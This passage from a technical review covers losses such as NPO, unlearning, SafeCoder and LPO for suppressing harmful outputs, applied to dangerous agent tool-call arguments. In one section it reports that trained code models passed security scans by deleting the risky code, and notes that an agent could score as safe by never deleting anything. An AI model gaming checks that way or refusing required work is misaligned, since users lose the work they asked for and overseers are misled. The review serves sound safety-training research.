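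NPO solves only part of the problem for a rare tool call, because its weight depends on how far the probability has fallen since training began, not on how small it is. Even if a token starts at a probability of one in a million, NPO pushes it down at nearly full strength at first, so NPO would limit the damage in the `billing` example but not prevent it.

A narrow mask does remove one complication noted in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), which is that the size of an NPO update can vary with response length. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% less likely, the probability of the whole response falls to 0.6% of its original value, and the weight with β = 1 drops to about 0.01. When the mask covers only the decisive token of an argument, the ratio r depends only on that token.

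### What later work found about NPO

Later experiments showed that slower divergence doesn't reliably prevent collapse. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports scores on a benchmark where a model has to forget some news articles and remember others. The original model scored 55.2 on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Without a retain loss, gradient ascent and NPO both reduced this to 0.0. With a retain loss, NPO scored 40.5, but it still remembered much of the unwanted articles. It scored 54.6 on facts from them, compared with 63.9 for the original model and 33.1 for a model that had never seen them.

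In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tested whether a narrower mask would help, which is especially relevant to penalising a single argument. On TOFU, ordinary NPO reduced the model's usefulness score from 0.76 to 0.11. They then used GPT-4 to separate words that carried unwanted facts from general words and applied NPO only to the former, but usefulness still fell by 74%.

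In the same answers, the words that had no loss applied to them had also become less likely. Adding the ordinary loss on these words slowed the decline considerably, but didn't stop it. This supports protecting the neutral tokens of a harmful call, for example with the KL loss from SVEN, instead of only leaving them out of the mask.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to the softmax function. A model can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) makes the same point about gradient ascent. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the probabilities in NPO with the unwanted token's logit and compared it with the same logit in the reference model. When they combined this with the ordinary loss on general words, the model kept most of its usefulness and forgot about as well as it did with NPO.

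This loss might suit tool calls because lowering one logit alone multiplies all the other probabilities by the same factor, so there is no squeezing at that position. Penalising `billing` in this way would leave the ratio of `accounts` to `dana` unchanged. But lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output, so a model could reduce this loss that way and still write the harmful argument as often as before. The trainer therefore has to monitor the argument's probability as well as the loss.

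Even successful suppression of an answer can move a model towards text with the same meaning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of likely paraphrases of the unwanted answer. In a deletion command, the equivalent of a paraphrase might be `/srv/app/`, which refers to the same folder as `/srv/app`.

### RIFT

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different replacement to train models on their own wrong answers to mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, with a reward of 1 for each correct solution and −0.2 for each wrong one. The obvious loss, −r log π, becomes a weighted negated log-likelihood when the reward r is negative.

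In their instability theorem, Liu and colleagues state that this loss has no lower bound and that its gradient with respect to π approaches infinity as π approaches zero. Both statements are true, but from the second they conclude that training suffers from exploding gradients. For a single token, the gradient on the logit is 0.2(1 − p), so it never exceeds 0.2. The problem is again that this gradient doesn't shrink as p approaches zero.

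RIFT keeps the logarithm for correct solutions and replaces log π with π for wrong ones. The loss on a wrong solution then lies between 0 and 0.2. On a single token, the push becomes

0.2 · p(1 − p)

which is strongest at p = 0.5 and fades towards both ends, rather like the bounded loss 1/(2 − p). For rare tokens it behaves like a weak unlikelihood loss. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) derives the general reason: the gradient of a probability equals the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability itself, so an objective based on p hardly changes unlikely tokens.

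This is a problem for long texts because RIFT's formula uses the probability of the complete solution. A 300-token solution with an average token probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, so the penalty on it would have no practical effect. The appendix instead discusses the probabilities of individual tokens, where the penalty would matter. A tool argument of a few tokens largely avoids the problem.

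Liu and colleagues compared RIFT with DPO and with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the correct solutions. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Training problems | Correct solutions only | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | MATH | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | MATH | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | MATH | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |
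| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | NuminaMath | 35.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | NuminaMath | 45.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | NuminaMath | 39.0% | 41.6% | 42.9% |

RIFT performed best in every comparison, and on the smallest Qwen2.5 model it used less than half as much memory as DPO because it needs no reference model. But the runs on correct solutions used different training software and a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's, so some of the gain may not come from the wrong solutions.

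The experiments also provide little evidence about the choice of penalty. Liu and colleagues report no results for the loss they warn against in their theorem, or for the unlikelihood loss, which they reject as unstable. Average accuracy was 37.5% with a reward of −0.2 for wrong solutions, 36.8% with −0.5, and 37.2% with −0.8. They interpret these similar results as robustness, but one would also expect them if the penalty contributed very little.

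## Experiments on insecure function arguments in generated code

Experiments that train language models to write secure code are the closest tested case to dangerous tool calls, because a program's security can depend on one value that it passes to a function. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024) gives the example of `RSA.generate(bits=1024)`, which creates an RSA encryption key. These keys should have at least 2,048 bits, and a GitHub commit fixed the weakness by changing the argument to `bits=2048`.

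### SafeCoder

Each training example in He and colleagues' method, SafeCoder, consists of an instruction and two programs that carry it out, one secure and one insecure. GPT-4 wrote the instructions without mentioning security, so the model learns to write the secure version unprompted. A standard Python library, difflib, compares the two programs token by token and marks the tokens that differ. With i as the instruction and o as a program, the loss for one pair is

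L = −Σ_t m_t^sec log P(o_t^sec | o_<t^sec, i) − Σ_t m_t^vul log(1 − P(o_t^vul | o_<t^vul, i))

The changed tokens of the secure program get the ordinary loss, and those of the insecure program get the unlikelihood loss. The other tokens get no loss. In the pairs that He and colleagues collected, about 9% of the tokens are changed.

Even the RSA example can go wrong if the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits. The digits 0 and 4 appear in the same order in both numbers, so difflib would match them and mark only the 1 and the 2 of `1024`. The 1 is the first differing token and a good target. But the model probably gives the 2 a probability close to 1 after `bits=10`, so the unlikelihood loss would mostly push down the 2, as it did with `@outside` in the email example.

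To protect the model's other abilities, SafeCoder mixes the pairs of secure and insecure code with a normal instruction dataset 5 or 12 times as large, rather than adding a KL loss. It trains on both in a single run and uses the ordinary loss on the instruction dataset's complete answers.

Good pairs of vulnerable and fixed code were scarce. He et al. started with 145 million GitHub commits and used keywords and size limits to select 150,000 that might be security fixes. They then ran CodeQL, a static analyser (a program that looks for known weaknesses in code without running it), on the code from before and after each change. This confirmed 1,211 fixes, and after rebalancing and cleaning they kept 465 pairs. Adding SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268.

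Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 60 tasks likely to produce a particular security weakness, and CodeQL checked whether each program contained that weakness. The table compares SafeCoder with training on the normal instruction data alone, both on security and on HumanEval's coding problems.

| Model | Secure code, normal data | Secure code, SafeCoder | HumanEval, normal data | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
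|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-3B | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

Security rose by 21 to 30 percentage points, and HumanEval scores fell slightly for all six models. On MBPP, another coding test, only CodeLlama's score fell. Asking for secure code in the prompt improved security far less. A chat version of Mistral went from 54.7% to 57.4% on security when the prompt described the exact weakness to avoid.

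### What the masks and the penalty contributed

He and colleagues repeated the training for two of the models with one component removed at a time:

| Version | StarCoder-1B, secure | StarCoder-1B, HumanEval | Phi-2, secure | Phi-2, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.1% | 19.4% | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| No masks | 79.9% | 20.1% | 80.3% | 47.1% |
| No unlikelihood loss | 87.0% | 19.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |
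| Only SVEN's pairs | 74.1% | 19.2% | 69.2% | 44.6% |

Without the unlikelihood loss, the model still trained on the changed tokens of secure programs, and this alone produced most of the improvement for StarCoder-1B but less than half for Phi-2. The unlikelihood loss therefore helped both models, but by very different amounts. Using only SVEN's pairs hurt results more than removing either the masks or the unlikelihood loss, so a trainer with limited time might do better to collect more pairs than to refine the loss function.

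Removing the masks hurt security but not coding ability, which is surprising. Without masks, the text that the two programs share before their first difference gets both losses in the same context. The combined loss on such a token is

−log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5, so it pulls down tokens that the model is rightly almost certain of. Training like this should make a model worse at routine syntax, yet HumanEval scores were slightly higher than with the masks. The normal instruction data probably repaired the damage. If so, a trainer who penalises whole tool calls without such data can't expect the same result.

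### RSA keys in three languages

The average for StarCoder-1B hides some large failures, including in RSA key generation itself:

| Task | Before training | Normal data | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an RSA key size in Python | 85% | 83% | 100% |
| Generate an RSA key in Go | 74% | 54% | 24% |
| Generate an RSA key pair in Java | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash a password in Python | 30% | 97% | 3% |
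| Select database items in Go | 51% | 81% | 5% |

The newly collected pairs seem to have contributed to the failures. When He and colleagues trained the model on SVEN's pairs alone, 81% of its programs were secure on the Go key task, 93% on password hashing and 100% on the Go database task.

The new dataset had only seven pairs for weak encryption keys: three in Python, three in Go and one in Java. He and colleagues repeated rare pairs until each combination of weakness and language had at least 20 examples, but repetition adds no new contexts. A shortage of pairs doesn't explain every failure, since the category that includes the password-hashing failure had 23 Python pairs. Another possible cause is that penalising one weak option moved probability to another weak option, as happened with email recipients in the `billing` example.

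An agent trained this way could likewise become safer on average but more dangerous with one particular tool. The trainer would notice this only by testing each tool and argument type separately.

### Mixing in normal data or staying close to the old model

He et al. also compared SafeCoder with SVEN, training both on the same pairs. They changed SVEN to update all of the model's weights instead of training prefixes, and they replaced its contrastive loss with the unlikelihood loss. The main remaining difference was how each method preserved the model's other abilities. SVEN applied its KL loss to a model that had already finished instruction training, whereas SafeCoder mixed the pairs into that training.

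In tests of SVEN with eight KL weights between 0.2 and 25.6, larger weights preserved more coding ability but made the generated code less secure. SafeCoder avoided this trade-off and did well on both measures.

This result counts against relying on a KL loss alone to protect the neutral tokens of a harmful call. But the task of fixing a finished agent matches SVEN's setting, not SafeCoder's. He et al. state that SafeCoder doesn't address models that have already had instruction training. Mixing ordinary tool-use transcripts into the repair training could help, but their comparison didn't test such a mixture on a finished model.

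### Localized Preference Optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) replaces SafeCoder's two separate losses with one that compares the secure and insecure programs directly. The method, Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), adds masks to SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. With y⁺ as the secure program, y⁻ as the insecure one and |y| as a program's length in tokens, the loss is

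L = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σ_t (1 − m_t⁺) log π(y_t⁺)

Δ = (β/|y⁺|) Σ_t m_t⁺ log π(y_t⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) Σ_t m_t⁻ log π(y_t⁻)

Each π(y_t) is the probability of token y_t given the task and all earlier text, and σ is the sigmoid function. Δ grows as the changed tokens of the secure program become more likely relative to those of the insecure one. The constant γ sets a target for Δ. The last term is the ordinary loss on the remaining tokens of the secure response.

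Differentiating the first term gives the downward push on the logit of a marked insecure token with probability p:

(β/|y⁻|) · σ(γ − Δ) · (1 − p)

This is the gradient of the negated log-likelihood, multiplied by a weight that shrinks toward zero once Δ has passed γ. NPO's weight also shrinks, but this one depends on the comparison with the safe alternative. When the masks cover only the first differing token of each version, Δ depends only on the difference between two logits, and the loss is a scaled form of Jiang and colleagues' contrastive loss with an added margin.

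The researchers had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of Python programs covering 431 types of weakness, each with a short explanation of the problem and its fix. They ran CodeQL and another analyser, Bandit, on the supposedly secure programs and asked GPT-4o to fix the problems they found. This cut the share of these programs with a detected problem from 37.4% to 12.7%. Two more rounds of correction reduced it only to 9.4% and produced overcomplicated code.

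Models first trained on the explanations and secure programs with the ordinary loss, and then on the pairs with LPO. SecurityEval is a set of 121 prompts that tend to elicit weaknesses, and lower scores on it are better:

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary loss on secure code | SimPO, no masks | LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 56.0% | 29.3% | 28.8% | 20.9% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
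| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 14.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 32.0% | 11.4% |

The ordinary loss on secure code achieved more than half of the total reduction in insecure outputs in every model. Preference training without masks then produced almost no further reduction, whereas LPO cut the remaining insecure outputs by 29% to 64%. LPO lowered Mistral's coding accuracy from 37.1% after the ordinary loss to 28.7%, but slightly raised accuracy in the other three models.

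### LPO without its parts

The researchers removed parts of the method for StarCoder2:

| Version | Insecure outputs | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| No masks | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| No ordinary loss on the remaining tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| No written explanation before the code | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| No first stage with the ordinary loss | 12.1% | 35.5% |

The gap between 11.4% and 32.0% is not clear evidence for masking, because the run without masks is the SimPO run, which also had different settings. SimPO used β = 2 and γ = 0.5, while LPO used β = 10 and γ = 5.4. If Δ is near zero at the start of training, the formula above makes LPO's initial push on each changed token about eight times as strong as SimPO's. SimPO also had no ordinary loss on other tokens, and LPO needed a higher learning rate.

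A better comparison is between SimPO and the run without the ordinary loss, because both used β = 2 and γ = 0.5 and neither protected the remaining tokens. Adding the masks cut insecure outputs from 32.0% to 8.0% but also cut coding accuracy from 38.3% to 27.4%. Masking therefore seems to matter, although the two runs may still have differed in learning rate.

Part of that 8.0% may not reflect real security. According to *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, training without the ordinary loss leads models to produce incoherent or unparseable code, which an analyser can count as secure. The drop in accuracy also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding in unlearning that words outside the mask became less likely when no loss protected them. Both results favour protecting the neutral tokens in tool calls. LPO applied the ordinary loss only to the secure version's shared tokens, so the training rewarded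 that text as the beginning of a safe program. This avoids teaching an agent to start a call it shouldn't make.

### Setting the margin for a tool call

LPO's settings would not transfer directly to an agent. Suppose a trainer compares only `/cache` with the closing quotation mark in 20-token deletion calls. With β = 10 and γ = 5.4, the gradient weight falls to one half only when the logit of `/cache` exceeds the quotation mark's by 10.8, which makes `/cache` about 49,000 times as likely. If the response has 2,000 tokens, the required gap is 1,080, so the push toward `/cache` would be a hundred times weaker but in practice would never fade.

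Dividing by the number of marked tokens removes this dependence on length, but with the same constants the target gap is only 0.54. The gap in the deletion example is already 2, so the pair would meet the target even though the agent still deleted the application one time in nine. The trainer therefore has to choose γ/β based on the acceptable risk. For example, if `/cache` should be 10,000 times as likely as the quotation mark, γ/β should be about 9.2.

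### Masked preferences for structured settings

*MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a masked preference loss for output that is much closer to a tool call. A small Qwen3 model writes settings for the recommendation system of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. The settings include which product sources to use and how much weight to give predicted clicks. A program checks the settings and then applies them.

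The values that matter make up about 10% of each response. A mask called ActionMask compares two responses field by field and marks each value that differs in full. The preference loss applies only to these values, while the ordinary loss covers the whole preferred response. In the team's experiments, DPO tended to break the output format. ORPO, an alternative that includes an ordinary loss, preserved the format but diluted the differences between values.

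ActionMask changes ORPO's comparison so that it uses only the marked tokens. If g is their average log-probability, their odds are o = e^g/(1 − e^g), and the preference part of the loss is

−log σ(log o⁺ − log o⁻)

multiplied by weights that reflect past purchases. For a single marked token, log o⁻ equals log p − log(1 − p), which is the sum of the negated log-likelihood and the unlikelihood loss. Their pushes on the token's logit are 1 − p and p, so the total is 1 at any probability.

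The sigmoid reduces this push when the preferred value is already more likely. In the deletion example, the odds are about 5.4 for `/cache` and 0.13 for the quotation mark, and the push on the quotation mark shrinks to 0.023, compared with 0.114 under the plain unlikelihood loss. A loss without a margin can suit a choice between two acceptable settings, but it stops pushing too early when the worse option is a destructive path.

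In live tests on two Taobao services, the new method raised the share of visitors who bought something by 3.70% and 1.38% relative to ORPO. The method also changed how the team selected and weighted the pairs, so it is unclear how much the mask contributed to these gains. The rejected values were also only less profitable, rather than dangerous.

Other preference losses choose or soften the penalties automatically. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) trains only on the tokens whose log-probabilities differ most between the current and reference models. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces penalties on rejected tokens when it estimates that they would interfere with preferred behaviour, and never raises them above DPO's. *SLIME* (2026) adds an ordinary loss on the preferred response and another that discourages extremely low probabilities for rejected tokens. The second loss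 could preserve valid syntax in a tool call, but it would also counteract training meant to make a correctly marked dangerous value unlikely.

### Why SafeCoder looks weaker in later tests

SafeCoder's models did badly on LPO's benchmarks. CodeLlama with SafeCoder training wrote secure code 91.2% of the time in SafeCoder's own tests but only 48.3% of the time on SecurityEval, where CodeLlama without that training did so 44.4% of the time. On LLMSecEval, another set of prompts, three of the four SafeCoder models wrote more insecure code than their versions without SafeCoder training.

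The two evaluations counted different problems. He and colleagues used CodeQL alone and counted only the weakness that each task targeted. Most of their tasks also tested combinations of weakness and programming language that appeared in the training data. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* used CodeQL and Bandit, and counted any problem that either tool found. A program that avoided the targeted weakness but contained a hard-coded password would pass the first evaluation and could fail the second.

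LPO also had an advantage in its own evaluation, because the researchers had corrected its training data with the same two analysers they used in the evaluation. Its training set was about eight times as large as SafeCoder's and consisted entirely of Python, the only language in the test. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which loss is better. A fair test would train one model with SafeCoder's loss and another with LPO's on the same pairs.

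Different analysers can give different results for the same programs. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, scanned the output of a Qwen2.5-Coder model trained with SafeCoder. CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer, a third analyser, 65.3%. Of 21 programs from SVEN that a manual check found vulnerable, CodeQL caught 2, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Language models used as judges caught nearly all of the vulnerable programs but also flagged most of the safe ones.

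Some apparent improvements came from leaving out the risky part of the task. Dai and colleagues examined 20 programs that worked but were insecure before SafeCoder training, and that passed the security scan but no longer worked after it. In 12 of them, the model had simply removed the vulnerable code. Similarly, an agent could earn a good safety score by never deleting anything, even when its task requires deletion.

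Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, retested SafeCoder on five newer models and counted programs that were both secure and correct:

| Model | Secure and correct, untrained | Secure and correct, SafeCoder | Correct programs that were secure, untrained | Correct programs that were secure, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% | 52.7% | 76.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
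| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% | 52.2% | 69.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% | 58.1% | 75.3% | 84.6% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8% | 74.8% | 72.8% | 92.3% |

Among correct programs, the secure share rose in all five models, so broken code doesn't fully explain the security gain. But three models lost so much correctness that they produced fewer usable programs overall. For the smaller Qwen model, the share of correct programs fell from 91.0% to 63.9%. The finding by He and colleagues that SafeCoder barely reduces correctness therefore doesn't hold for every model.

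### From function arguments to tool calls

The basic setup of paired versions, masks and two opposing losses carries over well to tool-call arguments. Experiments with SafeCoder and LPO suggest that the loss on safe text will produce much of the improvement, and that the penalty can add substantially more.

The masks need adjustment, however, because difflib aligns matching tokens even at different positions. In the deletion pair, it matches the closing quotation marks and leaves the harmful call's mask empty, as SVEN's character mask would. In the git pair, it marks `--force` in the harmful command but nothing in the safe one, so the masked ordinary loss doesn't teach the model to end the command after `main`. Marking the first differing token in both calls avoids both problems.

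Static analysers are much less useful for judging tool calls than for judging generated code. A 1,024-bit RSA key is weak whatever the user wanted, so an analyser can reject it from the code alone. Deciding whether `/srv/app` is wrong requires reading the user's request and perhaps inspecting the folder. SafeCoder's pairs mostly teach the model something easier, which is to avoid constructions that are almost always bad.

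Paired examples are also harder to find for tool calls than for code. GitHub records millions of changes to programs, including security fixes, but a log of an agent's deletion doesn't usually contain the call the agent should have made. Huang and colleagues describe even matched secure and vulnerable programs as costly to construct. Templates could produce many pairs of paths or addresses, but the model might learn the template.

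The models in these experiments wrote programs in one go, without a live environment, so they didn't read tool results, retry after an error or act on files whose contents had changed. A secure-code rate of 92% may be useful when a programmer reviews the output before running it. But an agent's call runs as soon as the model writes it, so the same rate would mean 8 harmful calls in every 100 risky situations.

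## Loss weights and stability in tool-call training

If 8 harmful calls in 100 is too many, the trainer can increase the penalty's weight. But the penalty's effective strength also depends on how the training program averages the losses.

### How averaging sets the weight

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 trained tokens, of which 996 get the ordinary loss and 4 get the unlikelihood loss with weight α. A single average over all of them gives

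L = (1/1000) · (Σ_ordinary ℓ_t + α Σ_penalised ℓ_t)

With α = 1, the four penalised tokens hold 0.4% of the total weight. To match the combined weight of the other 996 tokens, each needs a weight of 996/4 = 249.

The trainer could instead average each group separately and add the results:

L = (1/996) · Σ_ordinary ℓ_t + (λ/4) · Σ_penalised ℓ_t

Here a penalty weight of λ = 1 gives each penalised token 249 times the weight of an ordinary one, so two projects can both report λ = 1 while the weights they put on each penalised token differ by a factor of 249.

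Averaging the penalty and the ordinary loss separately keeps ordinary tokens from diluting the penalty, but it makes each penalised token's weight depend on how many others the batch contains. In a 1,000-token batch with 40 penalised tokens, each has 24 times the weight of an ordinary token. If only one token is penalised, it has 999 times the weight, and if that token is mislabelled, the batch's entire penalty comes from the error. Dividing the summed penalty by a fixed number instead of the batch's count of penalised tokens avoids these swings.

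Tokens with equal loss weights can also have gradients of different sizes. If the 996 ordinary tokens have an average probability of 95%, the absolute gradients on their logits add up to about 50. For four penalised tokens at 11%, the total is less than 0.5 under the unlikelihood loss, so they need a weight of about 110 to match the ordinary tokens. Under the negated log-likelihood, they need a weight of only about 14.

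A large weight on one token can also reduce what the model learns from the rest of the batch, because many training programs shrink any update whose gradient exceeds a limit. At a weight of 249, a token with a probability of 11% gets a push of about 28, while an ordinary token's push can't exceed 1.

### When the same token is sometimes right

A quotation mark after `/srv/app` is wrong when the user wants to clear the cache and right when the user wants to retire the application. If the model can't tell the two situations apart, both losses act on the same prediction. Suppose the token is right in a share 1 − q of the examples and penalised in a share q. The average loss is

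L(p) = −(1 − q) log p − αq log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − q)/p = αq/(1 − p), and therefore

p = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + αq)

With α = 1, the model learns to write the token exactly as often as it is right. A larger α has the same effect as repeating each penalised example α times:

| Share penalised (q) | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
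| 20% | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

The top row could represent a labelling error. If an automatic labeller wrongly penalises a necessary bracket in 1% of calls, a weight of 10 makes the model somewhat less reliable, and a weight of 249 makes it omit the bracket most of the time.

Adding the ordinary loss on a safe alternative in the penalised examples strengthens the penalty's effect. When only two continuations are possible, this changes α in the formula to 1 + α. With q = 20% and α = 1, the token's probability then settles at 0.67 instead of 0.80.

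The negated log-likelihood has no such compromise. Its average loss is

L(p) = −((1 − q) − αq) log p

so training drives p towards 1 if αq is smaller than 1 − q, and towards 0 if it is larger. For q = 20% the boundary is α = 4. A weight of 3.9 eventually teaches the model always to write the token, and a weight of 4.1 teaches it never to. A trainer can't get an intermediate probability by tuning the weight, only by stopping early or adding another loss.

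### Weights inside reinforcement learning

Most experiments on penalties in real tool calls use reinforcement learning, where the weights come from rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates how much better or worse each sampled token turned out than expected, its advantage, and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly, within a limit per batch. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt and gives every token of a response the same advantage,

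A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the response's reward.

*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO is a weighted version of the ordinary loss. A negative advantage turns that loss into the negated log-likelihood, which pushes the token's probability down. Clipping, a per-batch limit, stops this push once the token has lost a set fraction of its probability, often a fifth. But the next batch starts from the new, lower value, so clipping slows the decline without setting a minimum probability.

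Suppose an agent writes eight responses and one of them deletes the application. With a reward of 1 for each safe response and 0 for the harmful one, the advantages are +0.38 for each safe response and −2.65 for the harmful one, so the failure gets seven times the weight of each success. In the formula above, q is 1/8 and α is 7, so αq equals 1 − q. GRPO is always at this boundary because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If every response counts equally, an opening bracket that all eight share gets no net push.

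Yu and colleagues deliberately made downward pushes outweigh upward ones by cutting the weight of correct solutions to a tenth while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. When allowed many attempts, the model solved more problems than it did after normal GRPO, because the surplus of downward pushes moved probability to solutions it had not sampled. The change also made the model prone to collapse late in training.

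The choice of averaging method can unintentionally bias training for or against tool calls. Suppose a correct response has 100 tokens, 20 of them in tool calls, and an incorrect one has 400 tokens, 80 of them in tool calls, because the agent kept retrying. Their advantages are +1 and −1. If the trainer averages within each response first, the tool-call tokens contribute +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel. If the trainer averages over all 500 tokens, the tool-call tokens contribute (20 − 80)/500 = −0.12, so training discourages tool calls in general.

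*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports an example of this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to solve mathematics problems with a code tool. Accuracy rose and then fell below that of a model without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer calls ran successfully. In 73.6% of batches, averaging over all tokens turned the overall push on tool-call tokens from positive to negative. Agents were also more likely to call a tool again after a failed call, which made incorrect responses longer and extended the penalty to reasonable attempts to recover.

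The remedy has three parts. It raises the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group by the same amount whenever their average is negative, adjusts the choice between using a tool and answering directly, and replays earlier calls from correct responses with the ordinary loss. The replay loss averages over tool-call tokens only, so reasoning tokens don't dilute it. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 4.6 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. For dangerous calls, a trainer would probably want to exclude the harmful value's decisive token from the increase in advantages, which would otherwise weaken its penalty.

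### Tripling the weight on argument values

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) tested a heavier loss weight on the argument values in tool calls. It addressed a harmless problem with a similar form, in which a model picks the right tool but writes a value in the wrong language. For example, a model asked in Spanish to add "pan sin gluten" to an order might write `add_item(item="gluten-free bread")`, which a Spanish-language shop system can't match.

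They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Spanish requests, with a reward that scored the language of each argument value. In some runs they multiplied the reward by three on the tokens inside argument values and left it unchanged elsewhere:

| Algorithm | Values in the right language, weight 1 | Weight 3 | Complete call correct, weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.0% | 77.7% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
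| PPO | 71.1% | 50.8% | 45.4% | 25.9% |

An appendix gives higher scores for the unweighted PPO run, 72.6% and 58.4%, which would make the fall under PPO larger still.

Chauhan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two algorithms rescale advantages. PPO rescaled them across a batch of unrelated prompts, which made it sensitive to the large variations in reward caused by weighting a few tokens heavily. GRPO compared several versions of the same call, so better values were compared directly with worse ones.

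The rescaling could do damage by penalising the syntax of correct calls. Suppose a correct call has 20 tokens, 5 of them in the argument value, and receives a reward of 2. Tripling the reward on the value tokens raises it to 6 and leaves the other tokens at 2, for an average of 3. Subtracting that average leaves the value tokens at +3 and the tool name, brackets and quotation marks at −1. This is only a possible mechanism, but a trainer can check for it by printing the advantages of a few correct calls.

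In this study, ordinary fine-tuning on correct calls scored higher than GRPO with the tripled weight. With the best checkpoint chosen on separate data, it reached 79.1% for language and 67.4% for complete calls. However, it lowered accuracy on English mathematics from 70.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO left that almost unchanged. The tripled weight amplified both rewards and penalties, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a heavier penalty.

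### Separate weights for names, arguments and reasoning

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResT*, give different weights to four kinds of token: format markers, tool names, arguments and reasoning. They start from the noise in the training gradient. For a token that the model samples from probabilities p_j, the expected squared size of the gradient on the logits is

1 − Σ_j p_j² ≤ 1 − e^(−H)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Tokens that the model is sure of therefore add little noise. If β_t is the noise that token t contributes, the weights that minimise the total Σ β_t w_t², with their average fixed at 1, are proportional to 1/β_t. In practice, Lin and colleagues use the average entropy of each kind of token as a substitute for β_t.

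Tool names keep the highest weight throughout training, while format markers lose weight and arguments and reasoning gain it. After each change, the method rescales the weights to an average of 1, so giving arguments more weight always leaves less for other tokens.

On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool calls, ResT beat plain GRPO by between 1.5 and 8.8 percentage points on four Qwen3 models. The largest gain partly reflects damage that GRPO had done: the 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% before training, 41.6% after GRPO and 50.4% after ResT. On API-Bank, another tool-use test, Lin and colleagues also tried the method with constant weights:

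| Model | GRPO | Constant weights | ResT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.3% | 67.8% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.5% | 65.8% | 70.7% |

Constant weights did worse than no weights for two of the three models, so much of the benefit seems to come from the schedule. Extra weight on tool-call tokens in ordinary fine-tuning also gave mixed results. On the multi-turn test, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 43.0% to 48.3% but changed the other three models' scores by less than a percentage point.

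These weights would be a poor choice for an unlikelihood penalty. In reinforcement learning, a high weight on a nearly certain bracket multiplies a very small gradient, but under the unlikelihood loss it would multiply one of the largest gradients in the call. Lin and colleagues also describe the reweighted gradient as unbiased, but unequal weights generally change the direction of the average update as well as its noise.

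### Falling likelihood in search agents

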